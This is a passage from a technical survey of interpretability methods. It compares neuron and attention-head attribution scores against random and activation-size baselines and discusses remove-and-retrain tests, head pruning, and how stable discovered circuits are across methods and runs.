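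These results show that a few neurons can control a behavior and that attribution can find them, but they only partly address the other failures. Averaging scores over examples works well here because verb agreement depends on a single contrast and each position in a fixed sentence pattern always plays the same role. On the more varied tasks of Li and Subramani, few neurons recurred from one example to the next. The experiment also measured only the choice of verb, so the 200 neurons may affect other behaviors too, like the neurons that Chang and colleagues removed. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) starts from the observation that some small groups of neurons serve several tasks, and searches for such groups.

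The experiment also did not compare RelP with ranking neurons by activation size. Removing 200 random neurons out of 459,000 would almost certainly not affect the verb, but removing the 200 most active ones might.

### How often neuron scores beat the baselines

The counts below cover the tests that included both baselines. In the row-removal tests, each count compares LRP, integrated gradients or their consensus with a baseline on one model and, for refusal, on one topic. In the test with written-in sentences, the scores come from the two masks, single ablation and integrated gradients.

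| Test | Better than random | Better than activation size |
|---|---|---|
| Rows to spare, 5% removed | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Rows to spare, 30% removed | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Important rows, 5% removed | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Important rows, 30% removed | 13 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Rows behind refusal | 45 of 45 | 15 of 15 |
| Neurons holding a written-in sentence | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Total | 132 of 135 | 88 of 105 |

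Neuron scores beat random choice in 98% of the comparisons and activation size in 84%. The comparisons aren't independent, because the consensus ranking is built from two of the other rankings and the same few models recur.

Random choice is also an easy baseline to beat when it isn't matched by layer. Eswar and colleagues matched the layers in nine comparisons, four on which rows to spare and five on refusal. Attribution beat random choice in seven of them, and both losses were with LRP.

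The count against activation size includes two doubtful tests. Removing 30% of the important rows leaves the models too broken to compare, and in the refusal test activation size had no positive or negative sign. Without these two tests, neuron scores beat activation size in 66 of 75 comparisons, or 88%. Of the nine losses, six are on rows, including three on Gemma's spare rows, and three are on sentences written into 0.1% of a Pythia model's neurons.

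## Removing attention heads and retraining

In the tests on neurons, the rest of the network could not adjust to the removal, so unusual activations may have caused some of the damage. Li and Janson's optimal constants reduce this problem with little compute. Retraining the network after the removal takes more compute, but also reduces the problem because the network is trained on such activations before the test.

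### Retraining on incomplete images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues developed this test for saliency maps in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and called it ROAR, for remove and retrain. They replaced the top-scored 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in every training and test image with the average color. They then trained five new classifiers for each setting, from random weights, on the altered images. If a map gives its highest scores to the pixels that identify the object, the new classifiers should have little left to learn from.

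Random removal shows how much the retraining matters. ResNet-50 classifies 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when 90% of the pixels are replaced at random. A ResNet-50 trained on such images reaches 63.53%. Lost information therefore explains only about a sixth of the original drop, and the rest came from testing the network on a kind of image it had never seen.

The table shows accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed, on one bird dataset and one food dataset. Lower accuracy is better.

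| Ranking of the pixels | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Guided Backprop | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad with squared values | 12.4 | 8.3 |

After retraining, three popular methods did worse than choosing pixels at random. Without retraining, they had seemed to work because accuracy fell quickly whichever pixels were removed. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 15 noisy copies of the image, did worse still. Squaring each gradient before averaging made it by far the best method in the table. Hooker and colleagues couldn't fully explain this, but they noticed that the squared version tends to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods remove scattered pixels.

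That observation points to a weakness of the test. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two random removals on photographs of birds, neither of which used the model. With half of each image gone, retrained accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one rectangle. Blurring a saliency map also makes the removed area more compact, and it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though it uses only the map and so can't add information about the model. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own maps raised their scores to the level of the best methods.

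Song and colleagues also prove that a map can get a better score by losing all its information about the model. To adapt their example, suppose the label is the first of two coin flips, and some badly trained models rely on the second. A faithful map of such a model highlights the second flip. A classifier retrained without that flip can still predict the label from the first, so the faithful map scores badly. A map that highlights the first flip regardless of the model always gets the best possible score.

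### The same test for heads

For attention heads, the procedure would be:

1. Score every head in the trained model.
2. Remove the top-scored heads, say 20% of them, by fixing their outputs at zero.
3. Train the rest of the network for a set number of steps.
4. Measure its performance on new examples.
5. Repeat with random heads, taking as many from each layer, and with several random sets and training runs.

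If the top-scored heads perform functions that the remaining heads can't learn, the loss after retraining should be higher when those heads are removed than when random heads are removed.

Step 3 can't start from random weights the way ROAR does. Before training, the heads within a layer are interchangeable because their weights are drawn from the same distribution. Removing the third head of a layer and training from scratch gives the same result, on average, as removing the seventh. Only the number of heads left in each layer matters, so every ranking would score the same, on average, as the layer-matched control. The remaining heads have to keep their trained weights or be reset to their weights from an earlier stage, such as the end of pretraining.

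Heads also differ from pixels because removing a head doesn't remove information from the data, as removing a pixel does. During retraining, other heads may learn to extract the same information that the removed head did.

### Pruning with and without retraining

The experiments closest to this procedure come from research on pruning, the permanent removal of parts a network doesn't need. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) pruned heads without retraining. They first zeroed one head at a time in an English–French translation model. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference when removed, and in four of those 8 cases the translations improved.

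To remove many heads, "Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" ranked them by the average absolute value of a head's output multiplied by the gradient of the loss. This is attribution patching with zero as the replacement. About 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's could be removed, lowest-ranked first, with no noticeable harm, but removing more made performance drop sharply. The gradient ranking worked better than ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone, perhaps because removing a single head has little effect when other heads can compensate for it.

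Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned heads while training continued. They multiplied each head's output by a trainable gate and penalized every open gate, so training closed the gates of heads the model could do without. An English–Russian model that kept 10 of its 48 encoder heads stayed within 0.15 points of the full model on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. On film subtitles, keeping 4 heads lowered the score by only 0.25 points.

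These numbers are far better than Michel and colleagues' results, although the models and methods differ too much for a clean comparison. Most of the heads that lasted longest had a recognizable role, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its object. But as fewer heads remained, some that had tracked neighboring words began to track grammatical relations as well. Voita and colleagues had frozen the decoder, the half of the model that writes the translation, to keep the encoder's functions from moving there, but the functions could still move within the encoder.

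They also trained small models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned ones. With 26 of 144 heads across the whole model, the pruned version scored 28.90 and the one trained from scratch 28.41, against 29.6 for the full model. Inheriting trained heads therefore helped somewhat, though the pruned model also had more training. The small models inherited no heads, so this comparison can't show whether pruning kept the right ones.

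### Best, random and worst heads after retraining

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) compared subnetworks chosen by attribution score with random ones. They fine-tuned BERT on nine language tasks and ranked its heads and MLP blocks by the score of Michel and colleagues. They then removed as many of the lowest-scored parts as they could while keeping at least 90% of the full model's performance, and called what remained the "good" subnetwork. The "random" subnetwork had the same size, but its parts were drawn at random from the whole model. The "bad" subnetwork contained the removed parts, plus enough randomly chosen others to reach that size. They tested each subnetwork as it was, then reset its weights to their pretrained values and fine-tuned it again.

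Each cell in the table shows the accuracy before retraining, then the accuracy after it. The tasks are deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2).

| Task | Full model | Good | Random | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.84 | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.79 | 0.60 / 0.80 |
| QNLI | 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.69 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.77 |
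| SST-2 | 0.93 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.69 / 0.89 | 0.62 / 0.86 |

Before retraining, the good subnetworks lead the bad ones by 16 to 22 points. After retraining, the lead is 12 points on QNLI and at most one point on the other two tasks.

The large subnetworks make this an easy test for the bad ones. Most contain over half of the model, so the good and bad versions have to overlap. If the good one keeps 60% of the parts, the bad one gets the other 40% and borrows a further 20% from the good one. A second experiment avoids the overlap by keeping only the parts that survived pruning in all five fine-tuning runs, usually 10–30% of the model. These are the results after retraining, where CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are) use correlations instead of accuracy, and QQP asks whether two questions mean the same:

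| Task | Good | Random | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| QQP | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| SST-2 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| QNLI | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| CoLA | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| STS-B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Prasanna and colleagues stress that the bad and random subnetworks did nearly as well as the good ones on six of the nine tasks. But on the three tasks missing from this table, no small subnetwork did much better than always giving the most common answer, so a tie there is uninformative. On the other six tasks, which a small subnetwork could learn, the ranking made almost no difference in three and a large difference in three. Before retraining, nearly all of these subnetworks were close to chance, so removal without retraining would have missed most of the differences.

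The amount of training data may explain part of the split. CoLA and STS-B have 10,000 and 7,000 examples, while MNLI and QQP have about 400,000 each. With enough examples, almost any set of heads might learn the task. QNLI, with 108,000, doesn't fit this explanation well. Training for longer doesn't seem to help. When Prasanna and colleagues doubled the training time of the large bad subnetworks from three passes through the data to six, their average score stayed at 0.68.

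The experiment favors the good subnetworks in two ways. It tested them on the same examples that had guided the pruning, and it drew the random sets from the whole model instead of matching them to the good ones layer by layer. Some of the advantage may therefore come from how the good subnetworks are distributed across layers, as with the rows that LRP selected.

### Heads that do almost nothing

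Spare heads are also common in newer models. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, studied 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each input, they zeroed the heads that seemed inactive by one of 12 measures, without retraining. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, within 1% of normal.

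The most reliable measure was the size of a head's output relative to the other heads in its layer, which came first in 8 of the 14 models. Looking only for heads that attend mostly to the first token, a common sign of inactivity, missed more than 7% of the inactive ones. The zeroed heads differ from one input to the next, since a head can be idle on encyclopedia text but active on computer code, so the 12% isn't a fixed set of heads that could be deleted permanently.

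*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect spare heads. In its simplified attention model, which has H heads and F hidden features to detect, removing about H − F heads causes little loss and leaves one head per feature. A low attribution score for one of these spare heads would be correct.

### A retrained network is a different network

The main objection to the test is that it evaluates a different network from the one that produced the scores. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this for images, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the original model very likely used the removed pixels. If accuracy doesn't drop, it may only be because other pixels contain the same information.

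With heads, the absence of a drop is even harder to interpret. Suppose heads a and b both carry the answer, with a = b = 1, and the output is w₁a + w₂b, where training happened to set w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0. Ablating a lowers the output from 1 to 0 and ablating b does nothing, so the correct scores are 1 and 0. Suppose we then remove a and retrain. If each pass through the data halves the distance between w₂ and 1, the output is 0.5 after one pass, 0.875 after three and 0.999 after ten. The longer we retrain, the closer the drop from removing a gets to zero, which is the drop from removing b, even though the scores were right about the original network.

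Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset to support the case for retraining. It has 16 features that share a source of noise, and only 4 of them contain information about the label. Removing the other 12 quickly ruins a linear model if it isn't retrained, but does no harm if it is. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining is misleading. But the best linear model for this data gives the 12 features nonzero weights, because subtracting them cancels the shared noise. The original model therefore does depend on them. Retraining shows that a new model can perform as well without them, which is a fact about the data rather than about the original model.

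So a ranking that fails this test may still describe the original model correctly. When a ranking passes, it identifies heads whose function the remaining heads couldn't relearn with the available data and training time, as on CoLA and STS-B.

For some purposes, performance after retraining is the right thing to measure. An engineer who plans to shrink a model and then fine-tune it cares about the final performance, whatever the heads did before. Someone who deletes heads to remove a dangerous ability also needs to know what the model can do after retraining. If a short round of fine-tuning restores the ability, the deletion offers little protection against anyone who can train the model, even if the scores were accurate.

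Researchers seldom run the test on large language models, mainly because it requires so much training. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five classifiers on each, or 2,700 in all. Half of these were for a variant that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs for eight methods, found this too many for ImageNet, and used a dataset of small images instead. Testing a single ranking of heads takes 75 training runs if the top, random and bottom sets are each removed at five sizes, with five runs per size.

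### Do the same heads appear in every training run?

Retraining from a new random start is a separate test of whether training produces similar heads each time. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 24 small transformer designs 50 times each and two versions of GPT-2 small five times each, changing only the random seed between runs of the same design.

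Heads with the same number in different runs don't necessarily correspond, so heads were matched by behavior. Each head's attention pattern on 100 prompts was compared with those of all heads in the same layer of another run, and the highest cosine similarity was recorded. A head's stability is the average of these highest similarities over all the other runs. In an eight-layer model, stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were the least stable in the deeper designs, and stability fell further on longer prompts.

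The matching probably makes heads look more stable than they are. Cosine similarity tends to be high for attention patterns, as it was for the saliency maps of qZACH-ViT. Several heads in one model can also match the same head in another. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbors within the same model, so a good match is easier to find in those layers. Two heads that attend to the same words may also add different vectors to the residual stream.

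The residual stream was more similar across runs than the heads were, though its similarity was measured differently. Different sets of heads can apparently produce similar residual streams. Training with AdamW, a version of the usual optimizer that keeps shrinking the weights, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models, with almost no change in how well those models predicted text. In later layers, zeroing the less stable heads tended to do more harm, but the correlations were small and noisy.

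Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights can also keep different heads after pruning. Across five BERT runs by Prasanna and colleagues, agreement on which heads survived was between 0.15 and 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so small differences determined which ones were pruned.

A score for a particular head applies only to one set of trained weights. Another training run would have produced different heads, but that doesn't matter to someone inspecting or editing that exact model. After fine-tuning, the scores need to be recomputed. A more general claim, such as that models of this kind develop a head that copies names, requires finding a head with that function in several independently trained models, though its index can differ between them.

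## Agreement between methods and between repeated runs

Even with fixed weights, a model's component scores depend on the attribution method and the prompts. If the scores reflect the model, a second method that estimates the same quantity should give similar scores, and so should a second sample of similar prompts. Checking this requires only a second set of scores, but the agreement must be well above chance to count as evidence.

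### How much overlap chance produces

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. If d is the difference between a component's two ranks and n the number of components, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Set overlap compares only the top M components of each ranking, and is either the number of components the two sets share or their Jaccard index.

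The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose two methods rank 1,000 components, with identical top tens and the other 990 in random order. Their top-ten overlap is perfect, but ρ averages only 0.03 because the unimportant components almost entirely determine it. Hanna and colleagues found a similar conflict when they compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact activation patching in GPT-2 small. EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to the exact ranking, but EAP-IG generally matched more of the exact top k edges for k up to 50, and its circuits were more faithful on several tasks.

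If two methods each pick M of N components at random, the two sets share M²/N components on average, because each component is in both sets with probability (M/N)². Two random sets of 100 from 768 neurons therefore share about 13 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so they rarely share more than 20. Three random sets share M³/N² components on average, which is about 1.7 in this example.

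The formula assumes that every component is equally likely to be picked, which is wrong if both methods tend to select the same type of component. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks. Two random sets of 70 components would share 7 on average, for a Jaccard index of 0.05. If both sets include all 28 blocks and 42 random heads, they share about 31 components and the index rises to 0.28, although the overlap in heads is no greater than chance. A fair chance level has to be based on random sets with the same mix of component types, as in a matched control.

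### Neuron rankings that vote on each other

The figures of 13 and 1.7 come from Antverg and Belinkov's *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021). They ranked the 768 entries of multilingual BERT's word vectors, which they call neurons, by how strongly each represents a grammatical property such as tense or gender. The Linear ranking uses the weights of a linear probe. The Gaussian ranking adds neurons one at a time, choosing whichever most improves a probe that assumes normally distributed activations. The Probeless ranking compares a neuron's average activation on, say, past-tense and present-tense words, without training a probe.

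In all 156 combinations of language, property and layer, the three top-100 sets had more than 1.7 neurons in common. The Linear and Probeless sets usually overlapped most. Probeless was the most consistent across languages. For grammatical number, its top-100 sets for Spanish and French shared 70 neurons.

These rankings measure what a neuron encodes, which isn't the same as what it contributes to the output. Antverg and Belinkov therefore also changed the selected neurons and looked at the model's predictions. Setting the neurons to zero had little effect, and in the second layer they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 without affecting the output. Shifting the neurons toward their average for another value of the property worked much better. When they shifted the 50 neurons that Probeless selected for Spanish gender, the model produced the same word in the wrong gender in 37% of predictions.

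In multilingual BERT, Probeless's ranking usually had the most influence on the model in this test and Gaussian's the least, although Gaussian's probe had generally been the most accurate. Gaussian's ranking had also agreed least with the others, which is some evidence that agreement is a sign of quality.

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, made agreement itself the measure of quality. Nobody knows the correct neurons for a concept, so they let the methods vote. AvgOverlap is a method's average Jaccard index with each of the other methods. NeuronVote first combines the other methods' rankings, giving more points for higher places, and then measures the overlap with the combined ranking. These are the scores for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over three layers and over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons:

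| Method | What it scores | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | Difference in average activation between words with and without the property | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | Weight in a linear classifier, with the penalties of both Lasso and Ridge | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | Weight in a linear classifier that sets many weights to zero | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | Weight in a linear classifier that keeps all weights small | 0.177 | 0.362 |
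| IoU | Overlap between the words that activate the neuron and the words with the property | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | Gain in a probe that assumes bell-shaped activations | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | Nothing | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The AvgOverlap expected by chance for these set sizes is 0.020, and every method scores well above it. Fan and colleagues report that the best methods share more than 60% of their top neurons, but that figure applies to the closest pairs, such as Probeless and LCA, which share up to 66%. An AvgOverlap of 0.269 corresponds to sharing about 42% of top neurons.

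Voting favors methods that are similar to others in the vote. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a "lobby" of similar methods could skew the result. Three of their six methods are the same classifier with different penalties, and LCA and Lasso share up to 64% of their neurons. Suppose someone adds a slightly altered copy of Gaussian, which provides no new information about BERT. If the copy has a Jaccard index of 0.9 with the original and overlaps with the other methods as little as Gaussian does on average, Gaussian's AvgOverlap would rise from 0.086 to 0.22, moving it from last place to third, just behind Probeless and LCA.

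Eswar and colleagues tested rankings by removing neurons, and their results show that methods can agree closely and still be wrong. On the attention rows of Llama 3.1 8B, the three rankings based on the size of weights or activations had an average Jaccard index of about 0.72 when each was used to select 30% of the rows, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. The attribution rankings agreed slightly less, at 0.63 to 0.68, even though one of them was the consensus of the other two. Despite agreeing more closely, the size-based rankings were far worse at identifying rows that can be removed from this model with little harm.

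Attribution methods sometimes agree because their formulas guarantee it, and such agreement can only serve as a check on the code. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses it this way. In that paper, three attribution methods, including integrated gradients, rank features identically (ρ = 1) when the target is a linear probe. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so averaging the slope along a path gives the same value as taking it at one point.

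### EAP-IG and RelP on the same task

Attribution methods that people treat as interchangeable often have a median rank correlation below 0.5, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. By the paper's criteria, this disagreement is informative only if the methods share the same output measure, starting point, path and way of altering the input. Otherwise they compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

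*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score another model's answers), compares how much each of 64 attention and MLP blocks directly adds to the final score with how much the score changes when the block is patched. On six pairs of answers, the rank correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.3, and it was negative on three pairs, including the only two where it was statistically significant. Late MLP blocks had the largest direct contributions but almost no patching effect, while early blocks had the largest patching effects. Both results can be right, because early blocks mostly act through later ones.

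EAP-IG and RelP should agree, since both are meant to estimate the effect of activation patching. Li and Subramani found that their scores for heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 on the same example. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, or 0.16 for circuits of neurons. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so these circuits differed more between methods than between tasks. For circuits of equal size, indices of 0.23 and 0.56 correspond to about 37% and 72% shared members.

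MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG's circuits in the two Gemma models, which partly explains its disagreement with RelP. RelP also relies less on the early layers.

A correlation of 0.36 is also consistent with both methods being fairly accurate. If two sets of scores each have a correlation of r with the exact effects, their correlation with each other must be at least 2r² − 1, which is 0.28 for r = 0.8. So both methods could have a correlation of 0.8 with the exact effects, but they can't both be above about 0.82. Running exact patching on the same examples would show which method is more accurate. The less accurate method might still be more useful, as integrated gradients were for the redundant pair in min(1, a + b).

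### The same method on resampled prompts

A single method can also give different results across repeated runs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues traced this instability from the effects of single edges to finished circuits. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and the "greater than" task about years.

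Exact patching measures an edge's effect without estimation error. When it was applied to every edge on every input for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often close to half the mean. With estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. EAP therefore adds noise to the variation already present in the model.

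This spread alone doesn't necessarily make an average unreliable. Averaging over 100 inputs divides the standard deviation by ten, which leaves an error of about 5% of the mean for a typical exact effect and 10% or more for EAP. Edges far above the circuit's cutoff will stay there, but an error of 5% can reverse the order of edges close to it. The variation between inputs may also be real, since different prompts can use different edges.

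To see how this affects circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original one, sampling examples at random with replacement, and ran the whole EAP-IG search on each. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets from the same generator. The circuit error in the table is the share of inputs on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

| What changes | Average Jaccard index between circuits | Average circuit error |
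|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

An index of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The Llama models were less stable than GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes formed separate clusters, as if the search jumped between a few distinct circuits.

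Oddly, resampling the old examples changed the circuits more than replacing them with new ones did. In theory, averages should vary about as much between bootstrap samples as between new datasets of the same size, so the datasets may have differed in some other way. The rows also cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven settings with the median circuit. On the "greater than" task, the overlap fell to 0.086 when they combined examples using medians instead of sums and used patched values instead of averages as the replacement. On the indirect-object task, the overlap was 0.071 when they averaged the gradient at only the clean and contrasting inputs instead of along the line between them.

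These two numbers come from very small circuits. The reported sizes imply that the "greater than" circuits have 10 and 28 edges and share three of them. Even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one, the index would be only 0.36. The indirect-object circuits have nine and six edges and share one. Even one shared edge is far more than expected by chance in a model with hundreds of thousands of edges, but one edge more or less changes the index a great deal.

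Circuit errors also differ between tasks. The two "greater than" circuits have errors of 0.20 and 0.19, so they do about equally well even though most of their edges differ. The nine-edge indirect-object circuit's prediction differs from the model's on 69% of inputs, so when it disagrees with another circuit, at least one of them is a poor explanation. The settings produce the most similar circuits on verb agreement, with indices of 0.53 to 0.96, but every circuit for that task has an error of at least 0.73.

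Méloux and colleagues list further limits. They computed exact effects for only one task in one small model. They tested only EAP and its variants, so RelP might be more stable. All three tasks have simple rules. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, which could hide a stable core surrounded by interchangeable minor edges.

Other work finds more stable circuits, often under easier conditions. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares circuits from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts and finds that a modified method, CEAP, gives more stable circuits than EAP-IG at similar faithfulness. It also treats each sentence template separately, because different templates activate different circuits. Mixing templates would explain part of the instability, since a mixed dataset averages over several circuits in proportions that change from sample to sample.

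*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average Jaccard index of 0.973 between runs on 100 classes of images, but the runs differ only in their random seeds. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* varies both the seed and the examples across three runs and still gets 0.8 to 1.0.

Agreement also depends on the size of the components. In *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of two models trained on proteins, about 83% of the attention heads that appeared in any of five circuits appeared in at least four. For neurons, the share was 36% in one model and 18% in the other.

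### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Unstable circuits could mean that the search is unreliable, or that the model has several routes to the same answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines this with a task that has only one rule. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. Four conditions each use words from a single training-data frequency band, ranging from rarer to very common, and a fifth mixes the bands.

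For each condition, the researchers generated three separate datasets and searched for a circuit in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The search algorithm, ACDC, ablates edges one after another and discards those whose removal hardly changes the output. Every circuit outperformed all 100 random sets of edges of the same size, though random edges are an easy control to beat.

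| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Two runs on the same band produce very different circuits, especially in the larger models, and changing the band adds very little to the difference. The circuits also work almost as well on other bands as on their own. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges recurred in all three runs on a band. Yet a circuit kept 99–102% of its accuracy when tested on the data from another run.

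The difference between word-frequency bands is statistically significant in every model, and rarer words give larger circuits in all but the smallest model. With only one circuit per band and no runs to compare, a researcher could easily have concluded that the model processes rare and common words differently.

The circuits share a common core only if it is defined loosely. Edges that appear in all five conditions recover 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges that appear in at least three conditions nearly match the full circuits in the four larger models. Requiring every run to agree therefore discards edges that the behavior depends on, which is expected if the model has spare routes and each run keeps a different one. In min(1, a + b), for example, one search keeps a and another keeps b, so their intersection is empty. Keeping the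 edges that most runs select works better, and doing so across the three runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

The paper's main measure of transfer is harder to interpret. It compares how much adding a band's "specific" edges to the strict core improves accuracy on that band and on the others. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band itself and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much. But in every model, the gain equals the gap between the core and the full circuit, while another analysis in the paper finds that edges from only one condition contribute almost nothing. The test seems to have added all edges outside the strict core, including those shared by two, three or four conditions. It would be unsurprising if those shared edges helped on other bands. This problem doesn't affect the accuracies in the table.

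Exchanging activations between bands also gives only limited evidence of a shared mechanism. Moving the residual stream from one prompt to another made the four larger models output the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the prompts came from the same band. However, this worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24, where the stream may already contain the finished answer. The result shows that the models store the answer in a compatible form across bands, but they could have computed it differently in each band.

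One result looks more like a real difference. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits from common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The paper attributes the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a repeat of the experiment on verb agreement, the circuits again transferred well, but rarer words did not consistently give larger circuits, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. This supports the paper's explanation.

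### Whole components, single edges and a positive control

Many studies test a circuit with all outgoing connections of its components, which can hide these differences because two circuits with the same components but different edges will score equally well. For the strict core in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this test gives an accuracy between 0.51 and 0.99, depending on the model, compared with 0.12 to 0.62 for the selected edges alone. The gain comes entirely from edges outside the circuit and is greatest in the largest model, at 85 percentage points.

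The paper's positive control uses the small transformers trained on two rules, copying from the prompt and answering from memory. Seven of ten such models learned both. In six of these seven, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged only copying, and ablating the MLP blocks in those same layers damaged only the memorized answers.

For these six, circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.789. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 that their sizes alone would produce. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can evidently detect a clean division between heads and MLP blocks. Two mechanisms that share most of their components would be much harder to tell apart, and the positive control doesn't test that case. The paper also leaves open whether the bands differ at particular token positions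 or in the features inside a component.

Switching the search method also changed the circuits. EAP-IG circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.28 to 0.60 with ACDC circuits of the same size. Redundancy may explain why two good ACDC circuits differ, but the two methods disagreed because the EAP-IG circuits performed the task poorly. In the four larger models, their accuracy was only 0.02 to 0.15. They needed two to five times as many edges to recover half of the model's accuracy.

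*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) disputes that different circuits amount to one mechanism. It varies many choices at once, including the search objective, the ablation, the output measure and the prompts, using only options from published work. The circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size (instability of 0.27 against 0.42), so they contain some information about the model. But their functional agreement was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.0146 (0 is chance). This result comes from one model and one task.

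The two papers may disagree less than they seem to. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, pairs of circuits from the four larger models are both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples. If their mistakes were unrelated, two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 79% of examples (0.88² + 0.12²), and two that are each right 96% of the time would agree on 92%. The observed agreement is about what chance would produce (a kappa near 0), so circuits can perform a task equally well and still fail on different prompts.

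### High overlap without faithfulness

An unfaithful circuit can overlap heavily with a good one, because missing one essential edge barely changes the overlap but can make the circuit fail. Earlier researchers had judged EAP by how many components its circuits shared with circuits that people had found by hand, and it did well. But Hanna and colleagues found that on verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had given too low a score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which the behavior depends on. Some of the heads it selected also had no incoming edges, so they received no information from the clean prompt. Removing these dead ends from circuits with 100 or 200 edges left nothing.

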